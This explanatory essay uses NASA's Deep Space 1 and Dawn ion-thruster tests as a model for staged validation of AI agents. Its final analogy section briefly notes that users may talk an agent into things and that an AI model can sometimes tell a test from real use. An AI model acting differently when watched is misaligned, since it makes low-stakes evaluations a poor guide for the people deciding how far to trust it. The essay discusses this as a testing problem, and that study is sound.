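# Deep Space 1, Dawn and the Staged Validation of New AI Capabilities

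## What was Deep Space 1 for, and why compare it with testing AI?

Deep Space 1 was a small spacecraft that NASA launched on 24 October 1998 to test twelve new technologies in flight. Probably the most important was an ion thruster, an engine that gives xenon atoms an electric charge and uses high voltage to shoot them out of the back. Its thrust is only about the weight of a sheet of paper, but it can keep pushing for months. According to NASA's *Deep Space 1 Launch Press Kit* (1998), it also gets up to ten times as much thrust out of a given amount of fuel as a conventional rocket. In 2007 NASA launched Dawn, a science mission to the two largest bodies in the asteroid belt that would have been impossible without the same thruster design.

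To engineers, validation means testing a technology under conditions like those of actual use to show that it does what its future users need. Deep Space 1 and Dawn together are an example of staged validation, in which engineers first try a new technology where failure is acceptable, then use the results to decide whether to rely on it where it must work.

Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar decision whenever they give a new system a more dangerous job. They have to judge whether good performance where the system's errors did little harm is usable evidence of how it will behave where errors could do serious harm. Deep Space 1 and Dawn are a reasonable place to start on that question, because NASA wrote down its goals for the first flight before launch, and the second flight then used the thruster on a mission that needed it.

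### The cost of going first

Ion propulsion was an old idea by 1998. McHale (1999), in *Ion propulsion successfully flies on Deep Space 1*, dates NASA's first ion engine to 1960. Laboratory tests and a few limited tests in space followed, but by McHale's account no mission planner was willing to risk an expensive spacecraft on an engine that might not work. Wesley Huntress, NASA's head of space science during Deep Space 1's development, said that managers of science missions were "reluctant to take the risk of using untested technologies".

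Each manager's reluctance made sense. The first project to fly a new device has to work out how to fit it into a spacecraft, how to operate it and what to do when it misbehaves, and has to pay for this out of a science budget. If the device fails badly enough, that project loses its mission. The second project gets the lessons without most of the expense. So every manager does better by waiting for somebody else to go first, and if they all wait, the device stays in the laboratory. *Results from the Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Mission* (Rayman, Varghese and colleagues, 2000) describes the burden on the first users as higher cost, higher risk, and resources diverted from science to the technology.

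By the mid-1990s this was a problem for all of NASA. The agency wanted to fly many small, cheap missions, but small, cheap spacecraft would be less capable unless new technology made up the difference.

NASA responded in 1994 with the New Millennium Program, a series of flights meant to test new technologies before other missions relied on them. NASA would pay for each trial as a separate effort, and later missions would use the results. This suited NASA because it would both bear the loss if a trial failed and gain the benefit if it worked. *The Successful Conclusion of the Deep Space 1 Mission* (Rayman, 2003) gives four criteria by which the program chose technologies: their importance to later missions, the size of the advance they offered, the high risk they posed to a first user, and the need for a flight test to reduce that risk. Ion propulsion met all four. NASA's *Program Overview*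 gives it as the standard example of a technology that still seemed too risky to use after decades of development.

Some of that risk was a matter of perception among the people who would have to approve the next mission. In 1993 the NSTAR project, the NASA effort that developed the thruster, listed what future users, customers and sponsors would need to see before they called it a success. Brophy, Kakuda and colleagues write in *Ion Propulsion System (NSTAR) DS1 Technology Validation Report* that one of the project's prime objectives was to convince future users that the engine was flight-proven. The test was therefore meant from the start to answer questions that came from these people's doubts.

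### Rules for a mission that might fail

The New Millennium program chose high-risk technologies because, as Rayman and colleagues explain, others did not need its flights. Many of the technologies would fly without a backup that could do the same work. Even if one failed and destroyed the spacecraft, the mission would not necessarily be a failure. The program was meant to help later projects avoid trouble, and it could still do that if engineers could diagnose what had gone wrong.

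That last rule applies only if engineers can find the cause of a failure. If the spacecraft had gone silent for no known reason, the mission would have cost just as much and engineers would have learned far less. Deep Space 1 therefore carried extra sensors to measure how the thruster affected its surroundings: magnetometers, plasma probes, and detectors for any material that the exhaust deposited on nearby surfaces.

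The team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission for NASA, took the logic seriously, at least in public. By April 1999 it had finished testing seven of the twelve technologies, and some had had problems. In JPL's release *Exotic Technologies Finish Road Test on Cosmic Highway* (1999), chief mission engineer Marc Rayman said that if everything had worked on the first try, the team "had not been sufficiently aggressive" in choosing technologies.

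NASA Headquarters and JPL agreed on four criteria for "complete mission success":

1. Operate five named technologies in space and measure how well they perform, and do the same for any three of six others.
2. Collect the data by 30 September 1999, then analyze them and send the results to interested organizations by 1 March 2000.
3. Use the ion thruster to put the spacecraft on a path that would meet an asteroid in fiscal year 1999.
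4. Assess how the thruster affects the spacecraft, and how it might affect scientific measurements on later missions.

The first criterion sorted the technologies as follows.

| Status | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Required | Ion propulsion; solar arrays with lenses that concentrate sunlight; autonomous navigation; a miniature camera and imaging spectrometer; a small deep-space radio transponder |
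| Any three of these six | A high-frequency (Ka-band) radio amplifier; a beacon system that signals how urgently the spacecraft needs attention; the Remote Agent, an AI system that plans and carries out spacecraft activities; low-power electronics; a compact power-switching module; a structural panel with built-in electronics |
| Outside the criteria | A miniature ion and electron spectrometer, so late that six weeks before launch nobody was sure it would be ready |

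These criteria are more specific than "see if it works". The first is about measurement, and Rayman and colleagues note that its wording allowed for some of the technologies to prove inoperable. The second made publication part of success, because if the results had stayed inside the project, the next manager would have faced the same first-user problem.

The third criterion was stricter, because a failed thruster could not have put the spacecraft on course for an asteroid. A well-diagnosed thruster failure might have kept the mission from counting as a waste, but the mission would not have been a complete success. A failure of the Remote Agent would have mattered much less, because it was one of six options and the project needed only three. Rayman reports that Deep Space 1 had met or exceeded all its criteria by the end of the primary mission in September 1999.

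NASA kept that primary mission to about a year, partly so that future users would not have to wait long for results. Rayman and colleagues judged that a short, intense flight was enough to evaluate most of the technologies, except for how long they would last. Lifetime matters a great deal for an engine that has to run for thousands of hours, and NASA addressed it mainly with tests on the ground.

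### A loss NASA could afford

Deep Space 1 was built to test new technologies, and these largely set the mission's requirements. Of the $152.3 million that NASA budgeted at launch, $3.7 million, or about 2.4%, was for science. The spacecraft did fly past the asteroid Braille in 1999 and Comet Borrelly in 2001, and it sent home some of the best pictures of a comet that anyone had taken. But NASA's *Deep Space 1* lists the asteroid as a bonus target, and the comet belonged to an extended mission that began after the technology tests were over. The asteroid flyby played a small part in the testing, because Rayman and colleagues had left the last 5% of the navigation system's tests for it.

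The more scientific results a test flight has to deliver, the more is lost if it fails. The New Millennium program learned this on other missions. SpaceNews reported in 2006 that NASA had redefined the program in 2000 to focus on what validation needed, with any science incidental. The article described earlier setbacks as a lesson in the danger of adding science requirements to flights that were risky by design.

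Deep Space 1 depended on several of the new technologies it was testing. Its single ion engine was its main propulsion. The solar arrays, the transponder and part of the navigation software were just as necessary. They had to work as soon as the spacecraft separated from its rocket, because the battery held only a few hours of energy.

The people in charge of Deep Space 1 worried about losing it. *Experiences in managing a "faster, better, cheaper" deep space project* (Lehman, Livesay and colleagues, 2000), written by the mission's own managers, sums up their philosophy as "take risk but don't fail". Early on, their customer pressed for high risk to force breakthroughs. Then the customer changed, and the risk looked worse and worse as launch approached. The project went through many extra reviews and much rework, and it launched with the risk of failure still above the customer's "comfort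 level".

The stakes were low in the sense that NASA had limited the damage a failure could do, though it had deliberately accepted a high chance of failure. Rayman and colleagues reasoned that with many spacecraft in flight, the loss of any one would be relatively small. They were writing about NASA's planned fleet of small missions, not Deep Space 1 in particular, but the reasoning applies to it because no irreplaceable scientific goal depended on the flight and the agency could carry on without it. The New Millennium program's later history gives this some support. The program continued after losing its next deep-space mission, Deep Space 2, when the lander carrying it crashed on Mars, although that mission's two miniature probes were a smaller loss than a $150 million mission would have been.

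Dawn was a science mission in NASA's Discovery Program, which sets strict cost limits. Rayman, Fraschetti and colleagues (2006), in *Dawn*, describe its ion system as an expanded version of the one on Deep Space 1. Deep Space 1 had flown past its targets at more than 15 kilometers per second, but Dawn had to slow down enough to orbit Vesta, then leave and enter orbit around Ceres. For these maneuvers it carried 425 kilograms of xenon, compared with 81.5 on Deep Space 1, and three ion thrusters, two that it needed and one spare. It had no backup for ion propulsion itself, and NASA's *Ion Propulsion* states that the mission would have been impossible without its ion thrusters. Dawn reached Vesta in 2011 and Ceres in 2015, and according to JPL's *NASA's Dawn Mission to Asteroid Belt Comes to End* (2018), it was the first spacecraft to orbit two destinations beyond Earth.

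### From a thruster to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or sending commands, and not only by answering questions. An online shop might want an agent to handle refunds. For the first month, the agent reads each complaint and drafts a decision, which a clerk approves or corrects before any money moves. A bad draft takes the clerk a minute to fix, so this is a low-stakes stage, a trial in which the shop can absorb or reverse any likely failure.

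Then the shop lets the agent issue refunds by itself overnight, with no limit on the amount. One misread rule could send thousands of payments before anyone wakes up, to people who will not return the money, and the shop might not survive. This is high-stakes use, in which one failure can cause an irreversible loss. If the shop limited each refund to $50 and set a modest cap on each night's total, the same change would probably still count as low-stakes. The software is the same in both cases, so the stakes depend on how much power the shop gives it and how much money the shop can afford to lose.

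How well the month of good drafts predicts the agent's work alone at night depends on carry-over, the degree to which a result from one stage holds for a later version, task or setting. The drafts are decent evidence of how well the agent reads complaints, but weaker evidence of what will happen once the clerk is gone, customers discover that they can talk the agent into things, or the developer replaces the underlying model.

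New Millennium, too, assumed that test results would carry over from one spacecraft to another. Rayman and colleagues wrote in 2000 that the program's spacecraft were not meant to be fully representative of future ones, but that the technologies on board were. Engineers could then learn something about a thruster on one spacecraft from how a thruster of the same kind had worked on another. That assumption is plausible for a machine with a fixed design and well-understood physics, though NASA still had to check it. It is much less obvious what the equivalent of "the same thruster" would be for an AI agent.

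The shop could adopt some of the program's habits. It could write down in advance what it will measure, choose cases that the agent might get wrong, and treat a bad draft with a known cause as a useful result. If the clerk corrects nothing for a month, the agent may be excellent, but it's also possible that the complaints were easy or that the clerk stopped reading the drafts.

The parallel with AI testing is not an established doctrine. NASA created New Millennium to get new technology onto spacecraft, not to settle how far to trust a machine that makes decisions. Deep Space 1 followed by Dawn is also only one example, and it looks instructive partly because both missions went well. One obvious weakness of the comparison is that an AI model, unlike a thruster, can sometimes tell a test from real use. But the comparison does not rest entirely on the thruster, because Deep Space 1 also carried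 the Remote Agent software and tested it under the same rules.

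## How was the ion thruster validated?

NASA validated the ion thruster through ground tests and the flight of Deep Space 1. The flight is better known, but it would not have been enough by itself. In vacuum chambers on Earth, engineers ran thrusters for thousands of hours to learn how long they would last. The flight tested whether the thruster would work properly as part of a complete spacecraft.

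### Inside the engine

The NSTAR thruster is a chamber about 30 centimeters across, with two metal grids at its open end. It makes thrust in three steps:

1. Xenon gas flows into the chamber, where a device called a hollow cathode gives off electrons. An electron that hits a xenon atom can knock another electron loose, which leaves the atom with a positive charge. The charged atom is an ion. Magnets around the chamber make this step more efficient.
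2. The ions drift toward the grids, two sheets of molybdenum full of small holes. A difference of up to 1,280 volts between the grids pulls the ions through the holes and shoots them into space at more than 30 kilometers per second.
3. The engine also has to get rid of the electrons left over from the first step. Otherwise the spacecraft would build up a large negative charge and pull the ions back. A second cathode outside the chamber, the neutralizer, sprays the electrons into the beam.

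Brinza, Henry and colleagues report in *Ion Propulsion Subsystem Environmental Effects on Deep Space 1* that 80% to 90% of the xenon becomes ions. The rest drifts out slowly through the grids as ordinary gas. A fast ion from the beam can take an electron from one of these slow atoms as it passes. The fast ion then continues as a neutral atom, leaving behind a slow ion.

Engineers had to worry about wear, contamination and interference from these slow ions. The outer grid has a negative voltage, so it attracts nearby slow ions, which hit it hard enough to knock metal off. Over thousands of hours, this widens the grid's holes. Some of the loose metal can land on the spacecraft. Other slow ions spread around the spacecraft in a thin plasma, a cloud of charged particles that sensitive instruments can pick up.

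### What a fast exhaust is worth

The rocket equation gives the reason to put up with all this:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv, or delta-v, is the total change in velocity that a propulsion system gives a spacecraft. The exhaust speed is v, the spacecraft's mass with its propellant is m₀, its mass once the propellant is gone is m₁, and ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for the propellant gives:

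propellant = m₁ × (e^(Δv/v) − 1)

Suppose a spacecraft weighs 400 kilograms empty and needs a delta-v of 4.5 kilometers per second, the amount NASA wanted from the ion system on Deep Space 1. A chemical engine has an exhaust speed of roughly 3 kilometers per second, so the ratio of delta-v to exhaust speed is 1.5 and the spacecraft needs about 1,390 kilograms of propellant, more than three times its empty weight. An ion engine with an exhaust speed of 30 kilometers per second reduces the ratio to 0.15 and the propellant to 65 kilograms.

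The exact ratio between the two engines does not matter much. Sovey, Rawlin and Patterson (2001), in *Ion Propulsion Development Projects in U.S.*, say that ion engines get about eight times as much impulse from each kilogram of propellant as the chemical thrusters on communications satellites, not ten. At that ratio, the chemical version would still need about 930 kilograms of propellant. Deep Space 1's planners allowed 81 kilograms of xenon, more than the 65 in this example, presumably in part because the thruster's effective exhaust speed falls to about 19 kilometers per second at its lowest power.

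The gap grows quickly on journeys that need more delta-v, because propellant mass rises exponentially with delta-v. At 9 kilometers per second, the ion version needs 140 kilograms of propellant, while the chemical version needs about 7,600, or 19 times the weight of the spacecraft, which is too much to be practical.

The drawback is slow acceleration. At full power the thruster produces 92 millinewtons of thrust, which would add about 17 meters per second to this spacecraft's speed each day. Reaching 4.5 kilometers per second would take about eight months of nonstop thrust at full power. It would take longer in practice, because a solar-powered spacecraft gets less sunlight, and so less power, as it moves away from the Sun. An ion engine that wears out after a few hundred hours is therefore useless for this kind of trip.

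### Earlier flights

Other spacecraft had flown ion engines before Deep Space 1, and at least one had depended on its engine. Sovey and colleagues trace American flights back to the early 1960s, and many of those flights went badly.

NASA's Space Electric Rocket Test, SERT I, flew in July 1964 with two engines. One never started because of a high-voltage short circuit. The other ran for 31 minutes, long enough to show that a neutralizer works in space. In 1965 an engine on the SNAPSHOT spacecraft ran for less than an hour. Electrical arcs in the engine had apparently produced so much interference that the horizon sensors gave false signals and the spacecraft swung out of position. On two later satellites, liquid cesium propellant flooded the engines.

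SERT II, launched in February 1970, was much more successful. Its goal was six months of operation, and its two mercury engines ran for 3,781 and 2,011 hours. Short circuits in the grids limited both runs, and Deep Space 1's team encountered the same kind of fault 28 years later.

Engineers then worked on ion engines in laboratories for a long time, replacing mercury with xenon, which is cleaner and easier to test with. In August 1997, 14 months before Deep Space 1, the communications satellite PAS-5 launched with four small xenon thrusters to hold it in its orbit. Nine more satellites with the same system had launched by July 2000. Japan had also been flying ion engines on satellites.

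Deep Space 1 came fairly late in the long development of ion thrusters, but it used one for a different job. The thrusters on PAS-5 produced at most 18 millinewtons each and ran for a few hours a day to correct small drifts. The NSTAR thruster was five times as strong and had to move a spacecraft from one part of the solar system to another. As Brophy, Kakuda and colleagues explain in *Ion Propulsion System (NSTAR)*, the SERT flights had shown that ion thrusters could operate in space, but not that anyone could build one to the reliability standards of a real mission or that it would last long enough to be useful.

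### Seven risks, two kinds of test

The NSTAR project, which NASA started in 1992, listed seven risks that might deter future users. Engineers "retire" a risk when they have enough evidence to stop treating it as a reason not to go ahead.

| Risk | Why it worried future users | What retired it |
|---|---|---|
| Engine life | No ion engine meant for main propulsion had ever run for its full design life | Life tests on the ground |
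| Guidance, navigation and control | Weak thrust and large solar arrays make the spacecraft unusual to steer | The flight |
| Operating cost | An engine that runs for months might need a "standing army" of engineers | The flight |
| Contamination | Metal worn off the engine might coat the spacecraft | The flight, checked against a ground test |
| Science instruments | Plasma from the engine might spoil measurements | The flight |
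| Communications | Plasma might disturb radio signals | The flight |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | High power and strong magnets might upset other equipment | Power tests on the ground, then the flight |

The flight appears in all seven rows except engine life, which was probably the biggest obstacle. Engineers can run a thruster at full power in a vacuum chamber for as long as they can pay for it, then take it apart and measure every worn surface, but they could do neither with the thruster on Deep Space 1.

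Chamber tests are limited because they include neither a complete spacecraft nor the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun. The chamber's walls also interfere. Brinza and colleagues note that a chamber can create an electrical connection between the spacecraft's body and the engine's exhaust that would not exist in space.

The vacuum chamber tests and the flight therefore each covered what the other could not. Anyone who wants to copy Deep Space 1's approach for AI systems would need an equivalent of both.

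### Wearing out a thruster on purpose

A life test means running a device on the ground for as long as its mission requires, or longer, to find what wears out. In the first long NSTAR test, engineers planned to run a thruster at full power for 2,000 hours. After 867 hours, a part of the xenon supply failed, though it was not the type they meant to fly. They restarted the test and ran the thruster for another 1,163 hours. By the end, they had found several kinds of unexpected wear that might have destroyed the engine before it reached its design life of 8,000 hours.

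Engineers followed up with short tests, most between about 40 and 100 hours. In several, they compared how fast parts eroded with the inner grid on a fixed electrical connection and with it left floating. Then they changed the design and ran the improved thruster at full power for 1,011 hours.

The engineers chose about 1,000 hours for the retest because the original problems had appeared in both parts of the first test, each of which had lasted roughly that long. According to Brophy and colleagues, 1,000 hours was therefore the shortest run that could give confidence that the problems were gone. The engineers inspected the thruster afterwards and found that they were. It is sensible to run any retest for at least as long as the fault originally took to appear.

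The team waited until then to begin the main life test. A second thruster ran at full power for 8,192 hours, almost a year, before the engineers chose to stop it. It had processed 88 kilograms of xenon. This figure, known as throughput, measures wear better than hours do, because an hour at low power does less damage than an hour at full power. The thruster was designed to process about 83 kilograms, and it was the first ion engine for main propulsion to run for its full design life.

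The thruster produced essentially constant thrust throughout the test. Its efficiency fell slightly in the first half and hardly at all in the second. The engineers also learned what would probably cause the thruster to fail eventually.

The negative voltage on the outer grid stops electrons in the exhaust from flowing back into the engine, where they would waste power and might overheat it. As erosion widened the grid's holes, the grid needed a stronger voltage to hold the electrons back. The margin looked small at the end of the test, but the normal setting was at most 180 volts and the power unit could supply 250, so operators could raise the voltage late in the engine's life.

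The test also revealed a failure that nobody had predicted. Metal from the cathode had built up on an electrode half a millimeter away. If a flake came loose, it could bridge the gap and cause a short circuit.

This was strong evidence, but it had two weaknesses. First, it all came from running at full power, which engineers believed, but had not yet shown, was hardest on the engine. Second, the thruster in the chamber was an engineering model. Hughes Electron Dynamics had improved the structure and heat handling of the flight thrusters it built. The team assumed that these changes would not shorten the thrusters' life as long as the grids, cathodes and magnetic field stayed the same.

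To check both assumptions, the team put Deep Space 1's spare flight thruster into the chamber and ran it at several power levels. By March 2000 it had run for more than 9,400 hours and was behaving much like the engineering model. The test eventually reached 30,352 hours, which was important for Dawn.

### The first start

Deep Space 1's own thruster first fired on 10 November 1998, 17 days after launch. It ran at its lowest power for four and a half minutes and then shut down.

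Small electrical arcs between the grids are normal. When one occurs, the power unit briefly cuts the voltage, then restores it. If this happens 25 times in 90 seconds, the control unit turns the engine off as a precaution against a serious fault. The team tried to start the engine 14 more times, and it shut down each time.

The spacecraft had no second ion engine. Luckily, the flight plan did not require thrust right away, so the team could take two weeks to investigate.

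The engineers suspected that a piece of debris had lodged between the grids and was short-circuiting them. But they could not rule out a broken high-voltage supply, because safety interlocks prevented them from switching on the supplies separately.

The power unit had a circuit for burning away debris with a current of 4 amperes. Its designers meant it for the thin flakes of metal that come loose inside an engine after thousands of hours. Debris this early in the mission more likely came from the rocket or from work on the spacecraft before launch, and it could be much bigger, so the current might have welded it in place permanently. The team decided to study the circuit on the ground before using it in space.

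A gentler method had worked on SERT II. Turning the spacecraft toward the Sun and away again would heat and cool the grids, changing the gap between them enough to shake a particle loose. Over the two weeks, the team turned the spacecraft several times, taking the grids through a temperature range of more than 100 degrees Celsius. It also changed the control unit's software to send back rapid bursts of electrical data and devised a new test that could tell a short circuit from an open circuit.

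On 24 November the new test suggested that the grids were no longer shorted. The team then tried another start, mainly to collect better data on the failure, and the engine ran normally.

Rayman et al. and Brophy et al. agree that debris probably caused the problem and that heating and cooling probably fixed it. Nobody ever saw the debris or established where it came from, but the explanation fits the evidence and gave future projects a reason to keep the engine cleaner before launch. The Deep Space 1 team had already worked hard to keep it clean, and had even redesigned nearby parts of the spacecraft.

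This failure is a good argument for test flights. The thruster itself was fine, but more than 10,000 hours of running thrusters in chambers had not prepared the team for the problem. The debris probably came from getting the thruster ready and putting it on a rocket, which those tests left out.

### How well it matched the predictions

By the end of June 1999, the thruster had run for 1,799 hours, used 11.4 kilograms of xenon and changed the spacecraft's velocity by about 700 meters per second. All 34 starts after the first day's failures had succeeded, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

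The team measured thrust from the Doppler shift of the spacecraft's radio signal, the small change in frequency caused by a change in speed. Rayman and colleagues report that the thrust was within 2% of the prediction at every power level they used.

At the start of the mission, a given amount of electrical power produced almost exactly the planned thrust, partly because two small errors canceled. Brophy and colleagues found that thrust fell short of their calculations by up to 1.6 millinewtons. The power unit also seemed to be about one percentage point more efficient than it had been on the ground, and they did not know why.

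The way the engine aged was a better sign, because it is harder to predict correctly by luck both how an engine will perform when new and how it will change. Before the flight, the team had prepared one table of how much power a new engine would need at each level of thrust, and another for a worn one, based largely on the 8,192-hour test. In flight, the power the engine needed rose gradually by 12 to 15 watts and stayed between the values in the two tables.

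Where conditions in space differed from those in the chamber, they were usually less harsh on the thruster. Even a good vacuum chamber contains some leftover gas, which produces extra slow ions that wear away the outer grid. The current of ions hitting that grid was lower in flight than in JPL's chamber, so the life test had probably overstated the wear, which is safer than understating it.

### Watching the engine from outside

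The extra sensors that Deep Space 1 carried to study the thruster's effects numbered 12 and together weighed 8 kilograms:

- Two plasma probes and an ion analyzer measured the cloud of charged particles around the spacecraft.
- Two quartz crystals, whose vibration changes as material builds up on them, measured how much metal landed near the engine.
- Two calorimeters measured whether that metal changed how a surface absorbs and sheds heat.
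- A two-meter antenna picked up electrical noise.
- Two coils, one of which failed, picked up changing magnetic fields.
- Two other magnetometers measured steady magnetic fields.

One pair of contamination sensors, a crystal and a calorimeter, had a direct view of the grids, and a second pair sat nearby in the shadow of the spacecraft's structure. Engineers could therefore distinguish between metal that flew straight out of the engine and metal that arrived indirectly, which is very hard to do in a chamber. The amount of metal also gave them a rough idea of how fast the grids were wearing.

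To explain what happened at the first start, the team used the engine's own electrical readings rather than these sensors, and had to write new software to get enough readings. The sensors were mainly useful for quantifying the remaining concerns so that designers could account for them. Their results are in Report 3B of JPL's *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Reports*, and the thruster's are in Report 3A.

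### The six risks that needed a flight

Brophy and colleagues conclude that steering a spacecraft with an ion engine is no harder than usual, "just different". The thruster sat on a swiveling mount, so the spacecraft could steer with it in two directions and needed its small hydrazine jets only for the third and for large turns. It used about 7 grams of hydrazine a day with the ion engine on, compared with 10 with it off. One position sensor on the mount became so noisy that the engine pointed the wrong way, and the team stopped using that sensor. The onboard navigation software ran seven long burns, 912 hours in all, on the way to asteroid Braille.

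They were also satisfied about operating cost. Several propulsion engineers worked on the early part of the mission, but by the last burns the engine needed very little attention because software on the spacecraft adjusted it to the available sunlight. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for most of the other risks, because it relies on the system's own developers judging how many people the team needed, not on a comparison with the cost of a similar conventional mission.

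In the first year, over 3,500 hours of thrust deposited 25 nanometers of molybdenum on the crystal facing the engine's grids and 2.5 nanometers on the one in shadow. The rate in direct view was roughly what engineers had expected from the 8,192-hour test. Deep Space 1 suffered no apparent harm, but Brinza and colleagues warn that even less than a nanometer can affect solar cells and temperature-control surfaces. The contamination risk is acceptable if designers keep delicate surfaces out of the engine's line of sight.

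The engine's effect on science measurements depended on the instrument. The team took 12 exposures with the camera and spectrometer while the engine was off and 12 while it was on, and found practically no difference in noise. The plasma spectrometer detected xenon from the engine even though it was on the far side of the spacecraft. It could still measure the solar wind, whose particles have much more energy than the xenon.

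Magnetic measurements were a bigger problem. The thruster's magnets produced a field of about 12,000 nanotesla a meter away, while science missions normally try to keep stray fields at their magnetometers below 1 nanotesla. The field changed predictably with temperature, so scientists might be able to subtract it, but in January 2000 the team had not yet verified that it was stable over time. Brinza and colleagues also advised future users against measuring changing fields while the engine was running.

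The radio tests gave the clearest results. In one, the team pointed the exhaust at Earth, so the signal had to pass through it, and ran the engine at each of its five lowest settings. The signal was as strong as with the engine off. Tests at other angles and power levels gave the same result.

Electromagnetic compatibility was the risk with the worst history because of SNAPSHOT. Before launch, engineers connected a test thruster to the spacecraft's own power converter and a simulated solar array, and the system was stable. Brophy and colleagues strongly recommend this test to anyone planning to use ion propulsion. In flight, arcs in the engine produced electrical spikes about as large as those from the hydrazine jets. The strongest electromagnetic noise came from the motors that swiveled the engine. The team found some extra noise in the power and telemetry systems, which it attributed to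 the spacecraft's grounding, but the problem was far less serious than SNAPSHOT's in 1965.

### Riskier tests at the end

The thruster kept working long after NASA had what it needed to validate it. In November 1999 Deep Space 1 lost its star tracker, the only instrument that measured its orientation on all three axes. The team spent seven months getting the spacecraft to navigate with its science camera instead. Hydrazine was now running short, so the team often ran the thruster at very low power to help hold the spacecraft steady. This unplanned use accounted for more than 2,000 hours of the thruster's running time.

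After Deep Space 1 flew past Comet Borrelly in September 2001, it had no more science to protect, and losing the spacecraft would have mattered very little to NASA. The team then resumed testing, using xenon flows and electrical settings that it had considered too risky before the flyby. Rayman reports that the team completed all of these tests successfully.

Controllers switched off the spacecraft's transmitter on 18 December 2001. By Rayman's count, the thruster had run for 16,265 hours, although other published totals differ slightly, and had given the spacecraft a delta-v of 4.3 kilometers per second. All 199 starts after the initial failure had worked. The thruster had run for about twice as long as the one in the main ground test, but mostly at much lower power. It had used 73.4 kilograms of xenon, compared with 88 kilograms in the ground test, so its throughput stayed within what engineers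 had already tested.

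## What did Dawn rely on, and what did it still have to prove?

Dawn relied on Deep Space 1 for its thruster design and for experience in flying a spacecraft that thrusts most of the time. But each of Dawn's thrusters might have to process almost three times as much xenon as Deep Space 1's had, so Deep Space 1's flight could not show that Dawn's thrusters would last. That evidence came from a ground test. Dawn still had to prove that a spacecraft could use this thruster to enter orbit around another body.

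### What Dawn inherited

*In-Flight Operation of the Dawn Ion Propulsion System* (Garner and Rayman, 2010) traces Dawn's thruster design to Deep Space 1. The thruster was nearly the same, while the power units, parts of the controllers and the equipment that regulated xenon flow were modified versions of Deep Space 1's.

The flight team also followed Deep Space 1's routine. Most spacecraft coast for nearly all of a journey, but Dawn thrust for about 80% of its interplanetary cruise, according to Patel's *Dawn Lessons*. Rayman and colleagues describe a plan in which controllers would send four weeks of commands at a time, and the spacecraft would stop thrusting up to twice a week to turn its antenna toward Earth. The plan allowed a little over eight hours a week for these pauses.

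An ion engine changes a spacecraft's path continuously for years, whereas a chemical engine changes its velocity almost at once, so that navigators can measure the new path and correct it later. An ion engine's thrust also depends on how much power the solar arrays can supply, so navigators have to plan the path, the power and the thrust together. Deep Space 1's team had learned how to do this on the way to an asteroid and a comet.

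It had also learned to plan for missed thrust. If an ion engine stops unexpectedly for too long, the spacecraft drifts so far off its path that the weak engine can never make up the difference. Venigalla, Englander and Scheeres (2022), in *Multi-Objective Low-Thrust Trajectory Optimization With Robustness to Missed Thrust Events*, give an exact definition. Suppose the engine stops at time t, and let β(t) be the longest the spacecraft can coast and still reach its target once the engine restarts. The missed-thrust margin for the whole trip is the value at its weakest point:

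γ = the minimum of β(t) from launch to arrival

A spacecraft that could lose 60 days of thrust at most points, but only 10 days during one critical week, would have a margin of 10 days. Dawn's designers required a margin of at least 28 days throughout the cruise. When the Sun was going to block radio contact, they required 28 days plus the length of the blackout.

Deep Space 1 went two weeks without thrust in 1998 and suffered no harm, but only because its flight plan did not yet call for any. Dawn's designers had to build in such slack deliberately. A lighter spacecraft, or one with more power, can catch up faster after an interruption, so every kilogram of extra equipment and every watt used elsewhere reduces the margin for missed thrust. Patel warns that engineers cannot assess the margins for mass, power and missed thrust separately.

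### How much xenon each thruster had to process

If one of Dawn's three thrusters had failed at the start, the other two would have had to share the spacecraft's 425 kilograms of xenon, or up to 212.5 kilograms each. The table compares that requirement with the evidence.

| Case | Xenon per thruster | Share of 212.5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1's flight | 73.4 kg | 35% |
| The thruster's original design life | about 83 kg | 39% |
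| The 8,192-hour ground test | 88 kg | 41% |
| Dawn, with three thrusters sharing the work equally | 142 kg | 67% |
| Throughput for which engineers had qualified the design by 2006 | about 150 kg | 71% |
| Dawn, with only two thrusters | 212.5 kg | 100% |
| Life test of Deep Space 1's spare thruster | 235.1 kg | 111% |

Deep Space 1's flight and the 8,192-hour test both fell far short of what Dawn needed, even if all three of Dawn's thrusters worked. Only the life test of the spare thruster covered the requirement.

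The margin was modest. The 150 kilograms per thruster that Rayman and colleagues cite would have been enough if three thrusters shared the work, but not if only two did. That figure is about two-thirds of what the life test reached, presumably because engineers did not want to assume that every thruster would last as long as the one tested. To count the third thruster as a spare, they had to rely on the full test result, which came from a single thruster and left a margin of about 11%.

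Dawn's three thrusters eventually processed, on average, nearly twice as much xenon each as Deep Space 1's thruster. The running times were close, at an average of about 17,000 hours each on Dawn and 16,265 hours on Deep Space 1, but that comparison is misleading because Deep Space 1's thruster spent most of its hours at low power.

### Five years in a vacuum chamber

The life test of Deep Space 1's flight spare ion thruster began on 5 October 1998, 19 days before the spacecraft launched, and ended on 26 June 2003. *Deep Space 1 Flight Spare Ion Thruster 30,000-Hour Life Test* (Anderson, de Groh and colleagues, 2009) reports that the thruster ran for 30,352 hours, almost four times its design life of 8,000 hours.

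In August 2002, the thruster's total xenon use passed 200 kilograms, which an announcement carried by SpaceNews at the time described as the amount Dawn required. The test team then expected the thruster to lose the ability to run at full power that November. It was still running the following June, and the only performance loss Anderson and colleagues report is a drop in thrust at full power over the last 1,000 hours.

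When engineers took the thruster apart, they found a good deal of wear. Ions had dug pits all the way through parts of the outer grid and badly eroded the plate around the main cathode's opening. The cathode inserts, which give off electrons, were still in good condition. The engineers also found loose flakes in the main chamber, but Anderson and colleagues attribute these to the test facility.

When the engine ran at low power, material built up in the neutralizer. Engineers had believed that full power was hardest on the engine, which was probably true for erosion, but a test at full power alone could have missed the buildup. This mattered for Dawn, which would have to run at low power for long periods once it was far from the Sun.

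There are two accounts of why the test stopped. SpaceNews reported the official one in 2003, which was that engineers needed to inspect the worn parts for upcoming missions, and Dawn's designers particularly needed to know the condition of the main chamber. John Brophy, who managed Dawn's ion propulsion system at JPL, said at the time that the chamber was in good condition and that nothing would have caused the thruster to fail soon.

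Brophy later wrote that NASA had threatened to cancel the test every year because it wanted the money for a larger thruster called NEXT. NASA canceled it in the fifth year, although the test was still producing useful information about running at low power for long periods. In Brophy's view, the cancellation increased the risk to Dawn, which NASA had already selected and which depended on low-power operation.

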